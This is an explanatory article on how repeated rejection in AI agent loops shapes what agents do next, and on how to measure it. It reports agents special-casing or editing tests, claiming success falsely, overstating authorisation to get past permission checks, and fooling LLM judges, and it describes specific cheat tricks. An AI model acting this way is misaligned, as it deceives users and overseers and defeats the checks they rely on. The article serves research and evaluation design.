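# How repeated rejection in agent loops changes what AI models try next

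## Agent loops, rejections and the possible next moves

An AI agent is a language model that can act as well as write. The model itself only produces text, so a program called an agent loop carries out the actions specified in that text, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a payment. The program then returns the result to the model and prompts it for more text. It repeats this until a stopping condition is met, for instance when the model marks the work as finished or the budget runs out. Coding assistants like Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex run on agent loops, and so do agents that search the web or handle email.

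Agents often fail on the first try. A test fails, a website returns an error, or the user dislikes the result, and the agent tries again. Retrying is mostly useful, and human programmers work in much the same way. But after several failures in a row, an agent may start to behave quite differently. Some agents find the answer late. Others submit the same thing over and over, stop without explanation, edit the test they could not pass, or report a success that never happened. Anyone who builds a loop needs to know what makes each of these outcomes more likely.

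### Three attempts at one task

In a small invented example, a user asks a coding agent to write a function, `minutes`, that turns a written duration into a number of minutes, and supplies a file with six tests. The input "45m" should give 45, "2h" should give 120 and "1h30m" should give 90. The clock-style inputs "1:30" and "1:30:00" should both give 90, and "0:20" should give 20.

The program builds a prompt from standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's request. The model outputs a function that searches for the letters h and m, along with a call to run the tests. This is an attempt, meaning one submission or action that the loop then accepts or rejects. The checker is whatever makes that decision. Here it is the test file, but in other loops it may be a score, a second model that reviews the work, or a person. Three tests pass, and three fail because the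 function can't read a colon. A rejection is any signal that an attempt failed, and here it is a few lines of text listing the failed inputs.

The program adds those lines to the prompt and calls the model again, so the model now has the request, its first function and the test report. It writes a rule that treats the last number in a colon-separated time as seconds, the one before it as minutes, and the one before that as hours. The function now correctly converts "1:30:00" to 90 minutes, but it converts "1:30" to 1.5 minutes and "0:20" to a third of a minute. Four tests pass and two fail, so the program adds a second rejection to the prompt.

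By the third attempt, the prompt holds two functions and two test reports. Together they show that the rule counts from the wrong end. If the leftmost number always stands for hours, all six tests pass, and so would an input that isn't in the file, such as "2:45". The model writes that rule, the tests pass, and the loop ends when the model sends a closing message that requests no further action.

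Commercial loops follow the same steps. *How the agent loop works*, the documentation for Anthropic's agent-building kit, describes a session in which Claude runs a test suite, gets three failures, reads the files, edits one of them and reruns the tests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that OpenAI's version adds the output of each action to the prompt and queries the model again, so that the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. This reduces cost because the provider can reuse its computation for the unchanged beginning. It also keeps each failed attempt in the prompt, word for word, until the conversation grows so long that the program replaces the older parts with a summary. Anthropic warns that the summary may not preserve specific instructions from early in the conversation. After a long run of failures, the prompt may therefore no longer contain an instruction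 that ruled out a particular way of ending them.

By default, Anthropic's loop sets no limit on rounds or spending. It stops when the model writes a message that requests no action, and it labels the run `success`; a run that hits a limit gets an error label. A run can therefore be labeled `success` whether the model wrote a working function or falsely claimed to have written one. Labels for unfinished runs are not much more informative. In *ScienceIDE*'s (2026) tests on scientific software, an agent running on the Qwen model used up its budget on 37.3% of attempts, while one running on Haiku never did, and its unsuccessful runs averaged only 7.7 minutes. The paper cautions that how a run ended cannot by itself establish why the agent stopped.

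### What a rejection contains

A failed test is usually the most informative rejection an agent gets. The report on the second attempt shows that "1:30" returned 1.5 instead of the expected 90, from which a programmer can work out that the units are off by a factor of sixty. This detail makes the bug easier to fix, but it also makes it easier to fake a fix by writing `if text == "1:30": return 90`.

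Tool errors often carry far less information. A web service may return only the number 500, which means that something went wrong on the server. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent on Claude Sonnet 5 was asked to send $200 to each of a user's eight coworkers. The payment to the first, Alex, was set up to go through and then return a 500. The error would have looked the same if the payment had failed. In one run, the agent looked up its payments to Alex, saw that the money had gone through and paid the other seven. In another, it sent the payments again, starting with Alex, before checking anything. The extra $200 emptied the balance, and the agent paid the last coworker with the user's card. Both runs met all eleven requirements of the task's evaluator, which did not detect the double payment.

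Trying again is the right response when the agent chose a bad plan or a wrong parameter. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) points out that when the action succeeded and only the reply was lost, trying again duplicates the action. Some loops make part of this decision for the model. The loop in *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) automatically repeats a failed call at most twice, after waits of one and two seconds, and only if the call is on a short list of permitted queries. After that, the agent decides how to continue.

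A tool can also fail without producing a rejection, by returning incomplete or damaged data in the ordinary format with no error. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) contrasts this with a permission error, which nobody could mistake for real data. An agent that receives damaged data may never learn that there was anything to retry.

A low score shows an agent, at best, whether it is getting closer. If `minutes` scored 62 out of 100 and then 70, the agent would know that it was improving but would learn nothing about colons. A dissatisfied user's reply can be vaguer ("still wrong") or much more precise. In one of Bolin's examples, the user says that a new diagram is not bad but lacks the bike shed, so the agent knows exactly what to add.

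A reviewer, which may be a person, a fixed rule or a second model that approves and denies actions, often refuses an action for reasons of permission that have little to do with the quality of the work. In Anthropic's loop, the model receives a rejection message in place of the tool's result. According to Anthropic, it then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. But a different approach can still do what the reviewer refused. If the user refuses to let the agent edit the test file, the agent could propose a new rule for colons, but it could also rewrite the test file through a shell command, which is literally a different approach too. If the user gave no reason for the refusal, the agent has to infer that the user wanted to prevent that rewrite.

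### The moves open to the agent

Suppose that the second attempt at `minutes` has just failed. The agent could now do any of the following.

| Next move | In the duration task |
|---|---|
| Real fix | It reads the numbers from the left as hours, minutes and seconds, and every duration comes out right. |
| Same move again | It resubmits the right-to-left rule with the variables renamed. |
| Early stop | It ends the run with most of its budget unspent and no account of what is missing. |
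| Honest failure | It ends by reporting that four of six tests pass and that "1:30" and "0:20" still come out wrong. |
| Escalation | It asks the user whether "1:30" means hours and minutes or minutes and seconds. |
| Shortcut | It adds one line that returns 90 for exactly "1:30" and another that returns 20 for exactly "0:20". |
| Fabricated success | It reports that all six tests pass, although two still fail. |
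| Overstepping | It turns off the project's required check and merges the code, though the user let it edit only one file. |

A shortcut passes the checker without meeting the task's requirements. The shortcut in the table is special-casing, where the code detects the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Another is test tampering, where the agent edits, deletes or disables the tests, for example by changing the expected value from 90 to 1.5. Reward hacking is the general name for taking shortcuts, in training or in use. The term comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by giving it a numerical reward for good results. Held-out tests, which the agent never sees, catch special-casing well. For example, given "2:45", the special-cased function returns 2.75 instead of 165.

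Fabricated success means claiming a result the agent did not obtain or work it did not complete. This misleads whoever reads the report but does not affect the checker, so a loop that reruns the tests itself will immediately expose the false claim in the table, while the special-cased function will still pass. Agents also combine false claims with tampering with the checks. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a real session in which an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then announced that it had converted the integration tests. A language-model judge found severe overselling of this sort in 1.8% of the sessions it scored from a public collection, and severe weakening of review or monitoring in 1.9%. In traffic from Zhang's own organisation, Transluce, the figures were 0.1% and 0.0%. These are rates per session, regardless of how many rejections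 each session contained.

*Failure as a Process* (2026) examined failed runs of command-line coding agents and found that in 26% of them, the agent began to fabricate success at the point where the run could no longer recover. Only 18% of the failed runs ended shortly after that point. Most continued, spending money on a task the agent could no longer complete.

Overstepping means getting past a failure by acting outside the permission given, often for an ordinary reason. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that internal monitoring detected Mythos 5.1 working around broken permission checks to finish the user's task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

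*Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of office-software tasks, has a checklist of recovery strategies that separates retrying an action unchanged from retrying it with new parameters, switching tools, going back for missing information, waiting, and several others. Yet it puts giving up and being stuck in a loop under one heading, though these are very different outcomes for the loop's owner. An agent that gives up early wastes little, whereas one that is stuck can use up the whole budget. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on its Claude Mythos Preview model, mentions failed actions retried hundreds of times. An agent that gives up with a clear report has also done something useful, since the user now knows where the work stands. Some loops therefore offer an exit option, an accepted way for the agent to end the run by reporting that it cannot do the task properly. Escalation,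 which hands the problem to a person, is the better choice when only a person knows the answer. For example, if the test file had not settled what "1:30" means, further attempts would not have settled it either.

### How a fixed model changes its behaviour

Nothing in the loop retrains the model. Its weights, the billions of numbers that training set, are the same at the third attempt as at the first. What differs is the text. A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of the text it receives, and the attempt it makes is a draw from those probabilities. Write x for the original prompt, a₁, a₂ and so on for the attempts, r₁, r₂ and so on for the rejections, and θ for the weights. The attempt at step k is then a draw from

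p_θ(aₖ | x, a₁, r₁, …, aₖ₋₁, rₖ₋₁).

The model's parameters, θ, stay fixed during the loop, while each round adds an attempt and a rejection to the context. This change in context is enough for an agent to write a general function on its first attempt and a special case on its sixth.

It is also why loops work, since the model can find the real fix from the 1.5 and the 90 in r₂. But the record also contains the failed work, and there is good evidence that this affects what the model does next. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes an experiment that inserted varying numbers of errors into a model's history. The more errors there were, the lower the model's accuracy at the hundredth turn. Because the experimenters chose the errors, harder tasks cannot explain the drop. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports something similar with multiple-choice questions. Models often repeated wrong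 answers already in the context, even though the experimenters had picked those answers at random.

Recognising the mistake does not always help. *Contextual Drag* (2026) gave models a failed draft to start from in the Game of 24, a puzzle where the player must make 24 from four numbers. Even when GPT-OSS-20B correctly judged the draft to be wrong, it did much worse than it did with no draft. Nemotron models partly recovered, and some did better than they did without a draft.

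All three experiments measured mistakes, so they do not show that a record of failures makes a model more likely to cheat. They do support the fresh start, a retry in a new context without that record. A fresh start at `minutes` would remove the right-to-left rule, but it would also remove the test report that exposed the rule.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the tests it could not pass

Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, released with the model in February 2025 to explain how the company tested it and what it found, contains an early description of shortcuts after repeated failure. The section "Excessive Focus on Passing Tests" reports that the model occasionally resorted to special-casing in coding loops. Most often it returned the expected test values directly, but sometimes it modified the tests to match its code's output.

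The model typically began by trying several general solutions, running the tests, observing the failures and debugging. It sometimes wrote special cases for the tests that still failed, but only after repeated failures, and it often labelled them as such in a comment. Anthropic said this was more likely when the model struggled to find a comprehensive solution, the tests had conflicting requirements, or edge cases did not fit a general solution. The clock-style durations are a mild example of such an edge case.

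Anthropic traced the behaviour to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. User testing had missed it because it was infrequent in normal use and largely appeared only after multiple attempts. Automated classifiers found it in training transcripts, and the company put partial mitigations in place before launch. In the card, Anthropic recommended that developers who still ran into it use a system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of the context) to ask for general solutions, and monitor for excessive cycles of editing and testing on one file, comments that suggest test-specific handling, and unexpected changes to test files. Three months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 distinguished more precisely between hard-coding, which means writing a solution that directly outputs the expected values, and special-casing, which means writing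 one that is not general enough. Taucher (2025) quoted this passage on a forum for users of the proof checker Lean.

The 2025 account is only suggestive evidence. The section doesn't report how often models take shortcuts on the first attempt or the tenth. Runs that reach a tenth attempt are also mostly on hard tasks, so difficulty may cause both the rejections and the shortcuts. To separate the effect of rejection from that of difficulty, researchers need to measure the hazard, which is the probability that a first shortcut occurs at a given attempt among runs still going. They also need impossible tasks, which no legitimate solution can pass, so that any pass must be a shortcut.

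Newer models differ widely in how often they reward-hack. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a reward-hacking test with 25 scenarios. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) reports rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Low rates in a test may understate how often a model reward-hacks elsewhere. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment, presented as tentative, with a task designed to tempt models into a shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when told in the prompt that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

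So the builder of a loop cannot count on the model alone. Stopping work on `minutes` after two attempts prevents a special case on the third, but it also prevents the model from reaching the left-to-right rule later. If the loop allows fifty attempts, all six tests will probably pass, but the user won't be able to tell from the passes whether the code contains the special case or the rule. The builder must also choose what the instructions ask for, how much a rejection reveals, whether the agent can change the tests, which failures stay in the context, when to stop, and whether to include an exit option. The open question is which combination of these choices produces the most real solutions with the fewest bad endings.

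## Measuring how behaviour changes from one attempt to the next

A builder can test whether a change to a loop helps by running the old and new versions on the same tasks and comparing how the runs end. The builder needs a list of possible endings, a way to tell real fixes from shortcuts, and a record of the attempt on which each run ended. A mistake in any of these can make repeated rejection look more or less harmful than it is.

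### One ending for each run

For the shares of different endings to add up to 100%, each run needs exactly one label. The possible moves after a failure don't all work as labels, because some don't end the run, such as resubmitting the same code, and some can occur together. For example, an agent can special-case a test and claim in the same message to have written a general solution. For a coding loop, a workable list of endings is real fix, shortcut, fabricated success, overstepping, honest failure, escalation, unexplained stop, and still going when the budget ran out.

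When a run qualifies for two labels, the simplest approach is to use the label for the earliest event, or for the more serious one if both happen at the same attempt. For example, a run that special-cases "1:30" at attempt 3 and writes the proper rule at attempt 5 counts as a shortcut at attempt 3. The user will still care about the recovery, so the log should have a separate field for it.

Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, proposed a similar scheme for agents that exceed their permissions. Each attempt ends in approved completion, a safe stop, or an effect outside the permitted scope, or else the agent continues. Bouke checked 102 agent-safety evaluations against the scheme. Seventy-nine did not separate running out of budget from failing, only 26 gave safe stopping a full category of its own, and none released everything needed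 to track these outcomes from one attempt to the next. The audit's coders disagreed fairly often about details, but even with every doubtful case resolved in the evaluations' favour, fewer than half treated safe stopping as a separate outcome.

The evaluations also counted attempts in seventeen different units, from tool calls to minutes of clock time. For `minutes`, the natural unit is a submission to the test file. A loop that counts every shell command as an attempt reaches "attempt 10" much sooner, so its hazards can't be plotted on the same graph.

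A log of how runs ended can also mislead about the agent's tendencies. In one evaluation that Bouke cites, 23 of 25 runs attempted a prohibited action but only 3 carried it out. Bouke writes the hazard of overstepping as e = a × b, where a is the probability that the agent tries and b is the probability that the environment lets the action through. Tighter permissions mainly lower b and may leave the agent as willing to try as before. Conversely, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort a task but couldn't, because a misconfiguration had disabled the abort command. It tried to give up seven more times, but a log of how runs ended would show only that it kept going.

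Repetition needs a separate measure because it doesn't end the run. *Seq@K* (2026) reports the share of revised attempts that exactly match the previous attempt. Exact matching would miss the right-to-left rule with its variables renamed, so annotators also judged whether each revision addressed all, some or none of the feedback. Even revisions that addressed all the feedback often failed, because they broke something that had worked.

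### Tasks with no honest pass

On an ordinary task, a pass may be a real fix or a shortcut, and someone has to read the code to find out which. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by altering the tests so that no correct solution can pass. It builds on two existing benchmarks. LiveCodeBench contains self-contained contest problems, and SWE-bench contains real bugs from open-source projects, where a fix may involve several files.

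The tests were altered in two ways. A one-off change replaces the expected value in a single test, so that in `minutes`, for example, "2h" would have to give 121. A conflicting change adds a copy of a test with a different expected value, so that "2h" would have to give both 120 and 121. Agents can still pass a conflicting test by cheating. GPT-5 once returned an object that counted as equal to any string, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a function that counted its own calls and returned a different value the second time.

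Claude Sonnet 4 made the changes, but some of them left the tests passable. Zhong and colleagues therefore ran each altered SWE-bench test against two patches (sets of edits to the code). One was the known correct fix that comes with the benchmark, and the other was an empty patch, which changes nothing. If the correct fix passes, the task is still possible. If the empty patch passes, an agent can pass without doing any work. They kept only the tests that both patches failed, which removed 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. LiveCodeBench has no standard solutions, so they did not check its altered tests. The finished suites have 349 SWE-bench tasks and 103 LiveCodeBench tasks, each in both versions.

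The agent can read and edit the tests, and it gets up to ten submissions, with a report of the failed tests after each. It is instructed not to change the tests and to stop if a test contradicts the description. An agent that passes has therefore broken its instructions, so the pass rate can serve as a cheating rate. GPT-5's rate was 76% on the one-off SWE-bench tasks.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EVILGENIE*, object that many of these passes consist of correcting a wrong test, which would arguably be desirable if the instructions didn't forbid it. This objection matters less for measurement than it may seem. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, argued in 2025 that violating the evaluator's intent makes an evaluation invalid, whatever the model intended. But the objection matters to a builder who wants to predict what an agent will do under looser instructions.

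A pass rate on impossible tasks also groups agents that reported the faulty test with those that used up their ten submissions, and it counts failed attempts to cheat as honest behaviour. It does not measure how often agents take shortcuts when an honest solution exists. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) treats shortcuts on solvable tasks as a separate question and studies them with realistic multi-step tasks.

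### Tests the agent never sees

Researchers can use held-out tests to measure behaviour on solvable tasks. Gabor and colleagues took 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems and gave each agent a folder with the problem, a blank solution, a file of test cases and a script to run them. They had withheld a random 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem, without telling the agent.

Across Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, fourteen solutions passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. Seven were shortcuts. Three were what Gabor and colleagues call heuristic solutions, which work for many inputs without solving the problem. One heuristic they describe solved small inputs in full and printed 0 for anything larger. The remaining four solutions were honest attempts, but three were too slow for a large hidden case and one missed an edge case. A failed hidden test is therefore a reason to read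 the code, but four of these fourteen failures were ordinary bugs.

Held-out tests also missed some cases. Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed every test, including the hidden ones, because the tests covered the problem poorly. In other runs, Claude Code hard-coded answers to a few test cases and still failed the visible tests, so checking only passing solutions for shortcuts would have missed these runs. Sometimes it then tried a proper solution. Gabor and colleagues also flagged edits to the test files, but most of these were Gemini deleting the files after it had passed the tests, apparently to tidy up.

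Nine of the 154 problems were ambiguous. In one, any pair of numbers that meets certain conditions should be correct, but the test accepts only (20250126, 1). Codex hard-coded answers on four of the nine (44%), compared with 0.7% of the other problems. A builder who finds several shortcuts on one task should therefore check the tests before concluding that the agent is at fault.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, used held-out tests on much larger programs. Their 30 tasks range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine features. In a database task, for example, the agent sees separate tests for joining tables and for grouping rows, while a held-out test may join two tables and then group the result. The specification already requires such combinations.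 The measure is a gap,

Δ = (visible pass rate) − (held-out pass rate).

All the agents came close to a perfect score on the visible tests, but the gap grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. In the detailed analysis, the slope is about 27 points and describes the 90th percentile, so it reflects bad cases rather than the typical run. Code size explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

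A gap between visible and held-out test scores doesn't always mean that the model took a shortcut. One of the largest gaps did come from a shortcut, a C "compiler" written by Codex that was a 2,900-line table for looking up the visible test programs and printing their stored outputs. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. An earlier version in the same run was a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the search procedure chose the table because it ranked candidates by visible score. Such deliberate exploits were rare. Far more of the gap came from programs whose parts worked separately but failed together, such as a database that passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues count both kinds of failure as reward hacking, but it makes sense for builders to distinguish them, because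 an instruction not to cheat won't fix a badly designed database.

Held-out tests can also show at which attempt a shortcut appeared. The builder saves the code at every attempt and later runs the hidden tests on each copy, without reporting the results to the agent. Zhao and colleagues tracked the gap this way across the steps of their searches. The typical gap never disappeared, and the largest ones often grew as the search continued. When the checker produces a score, a second scorer can serve the same purpose. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes one that runs in an isolated container and recomputes the metric on data the agent can't reach.

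### Rejections written in advance

An experimenter can also decide beforehand to answer every attempt with "No, that's not right", whatever the agent submits. Every run then receives the same number of rejections in the same words, and can be compared with runs of equal length that contain no rejections. When *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) replaced the rejections with neutral messages like "Continue", the model's expressed frustration stayed flat.

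The drawback of scripted rejections is that they carry no information about the attempt. An agent that has already found the right answer is still told it is wrong, and may reasonably conclude that the checker is broken. Researchers also can't use scripted rejections to measure how often persistence leads to a working fix, because the script rejects working fixes too. The method is suited to studying how a model reacts to rejection, but held-out tests are better for studying what a real loop produces.

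### The hazard, worked through

After defining the endings and setting up an instrument, the builder can study when shortcuts happen. In an invented example, an agent makes 200 runs on impossible tasks, with a limit of four attempts per run, so no run can end in a real fix. At each attempt, the agent may take its first shortcut of the run, stop honestly, or go on to the next attempt.

| Attempt | Runs at risk | First shortcuts | Honest stops | Hazard | Share of all runs with a shortcut so far |
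|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 4 | 10 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 186 | 6 | 20 | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 160 | 12 | 24 | 7.5% | 11.0% |
| 4 | 124 | 15 | 20 | 12.1% | 18.5% |

The hazard is the number of first shortcuts at an attempt divided by the number of runs at risk, meaning those still going when the attempt began. After the first attempt, 14 of the 200 runs have ended, so 186 are at risk at the second, and 6 first shortcuts among them give a hazard of 3.2%. Dividing by 200 every time would give only 7.5% at attempt 4 and hide much of the rise, because 76 runs had already ended by then. The counts are small, so the 95% intervals are wide, from about 0.8% to 5.0% at attempt 1 and from about 7.5% to 19% at attempt 4. These intervals assume that the runs are independent. Often they aren't, because several runs may share a task, and the true intervals are then wider.

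To predict how many runs will end in a shortcut, the builder needs the last column. In total 37 of the 200 runs took one, or 18.5%. The same figure follows from the hazards. Write hₜ for the hazard of a shortcut at attempt t and gₜ for the hazard of an honest stop. The share of runs with a shortcut by attempt K is

F(K) = Σₜ₌₁ᴷ hₜ × (1 − h₁ − g₁) × … × (1 − hₜ₋₁ − gₜ₋₁).

Each term is the hazard at an attempt multiplied by the fraction of runs that reached that attempt. At attempt 4 that fraction is 124 ÷ 200, or 62%, so the term is 62% of 12.1%, or 7.5%. Adding the earlier terms of 2.0%, 3.0% and 6.0% gives a total of 18.5%.

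The 74 runs that stopped honestly ended without taking a shortcut. A common mistake is to treat them as missing data and multiply only the chances of avoiding a shortcut, which gives 1 − (0.980 × 0.968 × 0.925 × 0.879) = 22.9%. This calculation assumes that the stopped runs continued unobserved and took shortcuts at the same rate as the runs that did not stop.

*Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data* explains the same problem in medicine, using artificial hips. A patient who dies can no longer need a replacement for a failed implant, so an analysis that treats deaths as missing data overestimates the risk of a replacement. *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* notes that some readers interpret the inflated figure as the risk in an ideal world where the competing events don't exist. In the agent example, that would be a loop where honest stops are impossible. A builder who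 is considering removing the exit option might want that figure, but 22.9% is a good estimate of it only if the runs that stopped would otherwise have behaved like the rest. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* points out that the data can't test such assumptions. The figure could be anywhere from 18.5%, if none of the 74 runs that stopped would have taken a shortcut, to 55.5%, if all of them would have.

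By contrast, the 89 runs still going after attempt 4 ended only because the experimenter had fixed the limit in advance. It is safe to treat them as missing data from attempt 5 onward, as long as they are labelled separately from actual failures in the log.

For comparisons between loops, a regression can use every attempt. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) models the first time an agent claims a reward, over at most 20 steps, as

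log(h ÷ (1 − h)) = αₜ + β·X.

Here αₜ is a separate baseline for each step, X describes the experimental condition, and β measures how much the condition raises or lowers the hazard. The invented data would become 670 rows, one for each attempt started in a run.

### Why late attempts look worse

The runs that reach attempt 4 differ from the full set that started, so a hazard that rises from 2.0% to 12.1% doesn't yet show that rejection changed the agent.

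Suppose 100 runs are on easy tasks and 100 on hard ones. At every attempt, a run on an easy task has a 60% chance of a real fix and a 1% chance of a shortcut. On a hard task, the chances are 5% and 10%. These chances stay the same after each rejection. The shortcut hazard across all remaining runs still climbs, from 5.5% at the first attempt to 7.2%, 8.4% and 9.2% at the next three, because hard tasks make up a growing share of those runs, reaching 91% by the fourth attempt. Comparing runs with many retries to runs with few would therefore suggest that retries cause shortcuts, even though they have no effect on the agent's behaviour in this example.

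Persistence can have a similar effect. In some runs the agent makes an honest stop early, perhaps because it noticed a faulty test. A larger share of the remaining runs are then ones in which the agent keeps trying to pass, and these may be the most likely to end in a shortcut. Comparing only repeated runs of the same task removes the differences between tasks, but not these differences between runs.

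Selection can also hide a real change. If half the runs have a constant 20% hazard and the other half 2%, and nothing else ends a run, the overall hazard falls from 11% to 8.3% by the fourth attempt, because the runs most prone to shortcuts tend to end first. Zhong and colleagues found that agents cheated more on the impossible versions of easier SWE-bench tasks, possibly because cheating on a hard one still requires the agent to understand a lot of code, so harder tasks may not produce more shortcuts. A builder with only a log of ordinary runs therefore can't tell the direction of the bias.

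### Randomising the rejections or the retry limit

If rejections are assigned to runs at random, the groups differ at the start only by chance. An experimenter can stop a set of runs at the same point, make two copies of each history, add a rejection to one copy and a neutral message to the other, and compare the next attempts. Task difficulty can't explain a difference between them, since both copies share the same task and earlier work.

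A failed attempt in the prompt may affect the model even without an error message. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) therefore compares how likely a model is to write the same tool call before a failure, after a failure, and after the same call followed by a neutral result. Experimenters comparing two models should also give both the same history, because otherwise each responds to its own earlier mistakes. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) does this with histories of seven rejections. Similarly, *The Troy Moment* (2026) keeps an impossible conflict fixed and varies only the surrounding information, such as a claim of authority or a threat of punishment.

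In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments of this kind on ImpossibleBench problems. In one, agents in teams of seven could open a record of their teammates' work. The record was either empty or held honest code from six teammates, all of which had failed the faulty test. None of the 155 agents with an empty record cheated, but 14% of those that saw six failures did. No log of retries gives such direct evidence that a record of failed honest work can lead a model to cheat. But the failures belonged to other agents, and a model may respond differently to its own. In other experiments, Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only its label. Nearly all copied it when the label was "accepted", and most still did when it was "rejected".

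Randomising the retry limit shows how the limit affects the way runs end. The program randomly assigns each run a limit of, say, two, five or ten attempts, and the builder compares the share of all started runs that end in real fixes, shortcuts and honest failures under each limit. Ordinary logs can't replace this experiment, because users tend to stop runs that look hopeless. If the agent doesn't know its limit, its first two attempts will be the same whether the limit is two or ten, so a single set of ten-attempt runs also shows what a limit of two would have produced. An agent that knows its limit may behave differently on its last attempt, so each limit needs its own runs. In ImpossibleBench's SWE-bench setup with full tools, the agent learns from the prompt that it can submit up to ten times. In Bouke's audit, 90 of the 102 evaluations did not specify whether the agent knew its limit.

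Groups that are alike after randomisation can become less alike as runs end. Post, van den Heuvel and Putter (2024), in *The built-in selection bias of hazard ratios formalized using structural causal models*, describe this problem in clinical trials, where the patients still at risk in the two groups become less comparable over time. Suppose the runs that take a new exit option are exactly those that were about to take a shortcut. The hazard of a shortcut at attempt 5 will then be lower in the group with the exit, even if the option changed nothing about the remaining runs. Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026), in *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation*, suggest that other measures may be preferable for describing treatment effects. For a loop, the safest comparison is the share of all randomised runs that reached each ending by a given attempt. Hazards can still show when trouble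 starts.

### How well models detect shortcuts

When a task can be solved legitimately, large experiments usually use another language model to judge which attempts are shortcuts. Researchers can test these judges on impossible tasks, because any run that passes must have cheated. Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 the transcripts of passing runs. The judges caught 86–89% of the cheating on the LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42–65% on the multi-file SWE-bench tasks, where Opus 4 did better than Sonnet 4.

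In many of the cases the judge missed, the agent had a plausible excuse. In one task, Claude Opus 4.1 had to make a database tool use a new option name in place of an outdated one, but the altered test required the outdated name to take priority. The agent wrote code that preferred the outdated name and called this backward compatibility. The judge accepted the explanation, even though its prompt included a warning that agents may use this excuse.

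Gabor and colleagues had better results on contest problems. Their GPT-5 judge raised one false alarm and missed no cases on the unambiguous problems, though the whole set had only twelve confirmed cases. They gave the judge the problem and the final code but not the tests. It missed two cases where the code matched an incorrect test, which would have looked like an ordinary mistake without the tests.

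An honest failure can look like a shortcut, since both may leave the visible score above the real progress. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built a task to separate them. The agent has to match orders with delivery records, and its visible score is the fraction of orders in its report that it has marked complete. It can raise the score without doing the work by removing unfinished orders from the report or marking them complete.

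To label a run, Kezendirane replays it, undoes the suspicious action and recalculates the score. In an example with six orders, three runs all score 100% but correctly completed only half the orders. In the first, the agent did all six but got some details wrong. There is no manipulation to undo, so the score stays at 100%. In the second, the agent did three orders and marked all six complete. In the third, it did three and removed the others from the report. Undoing either of these actions lowers the score to 50%. The labels describe what the agent did, so they can't distinguish a deliberate shortcut from confusion.

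Kezendirane then tested judges on 60 runs by a small Llama agent, which included 14 attempts at manipulation and 35 honest failures.

| Judge | Manipulation caught | Honest failures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, cautious prompt | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 |
| Llama 8B, stricter prompt | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 |
| Two fixed rules | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 |

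Rewriting the small model's prompt only traded misses for false alarms. Given one manipulated run and one honest failure with an inflated score, Gemini rated the manipulated run as more suspicious about 80% of the time, compared with 64% for the small model with the cautious prompt. Gemini's interval is wide, from 66% to 93%, because there were only 14 positive cases.

Even Gemini's false alarm rate can be a problem when shortcuts are rare. If 1,000 runs contain 20 shortcuts and 980 honest failures, a judge with the same error rates would flag about 13 of the shortcuts and 28 of the honest failures, so about two thirds of the flags would be wrong. A builder who used the share of flagged runs as the shortcut rate would report 4.1% instead of the true 2%.

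The two fixed rules did best because they looked for exactly the two known tricks. When Kezendirane added a third trick, in which the agent completes extra orders to raise the fraction, the rules caught none of the 25 new cases. Gemini also caught none, usually because it described the extra work correctly but didn't count it as manipulation. The small model flagged all 25, but its explanations described things that had not happened.

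Measurements over several attempts depend most on whether a judge's error rate stays constant. A judge that misses half of all shortcuts at every attempt will roughly halve the measured hazards but keep their pattern. However, late attempts have longer transcripts, and Kezendirane cites work by Martin and Roger in which monitors missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity. If a judge misses more shortcuts in later attempts, a rising hazard could look flat. Error rates can also differ between models. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained models to follow a set of written rules and then rewarded them for reward hacking. Monitors caught a smaller share of these models' shortcuts than of the original model's shortcuts after the same reward training.

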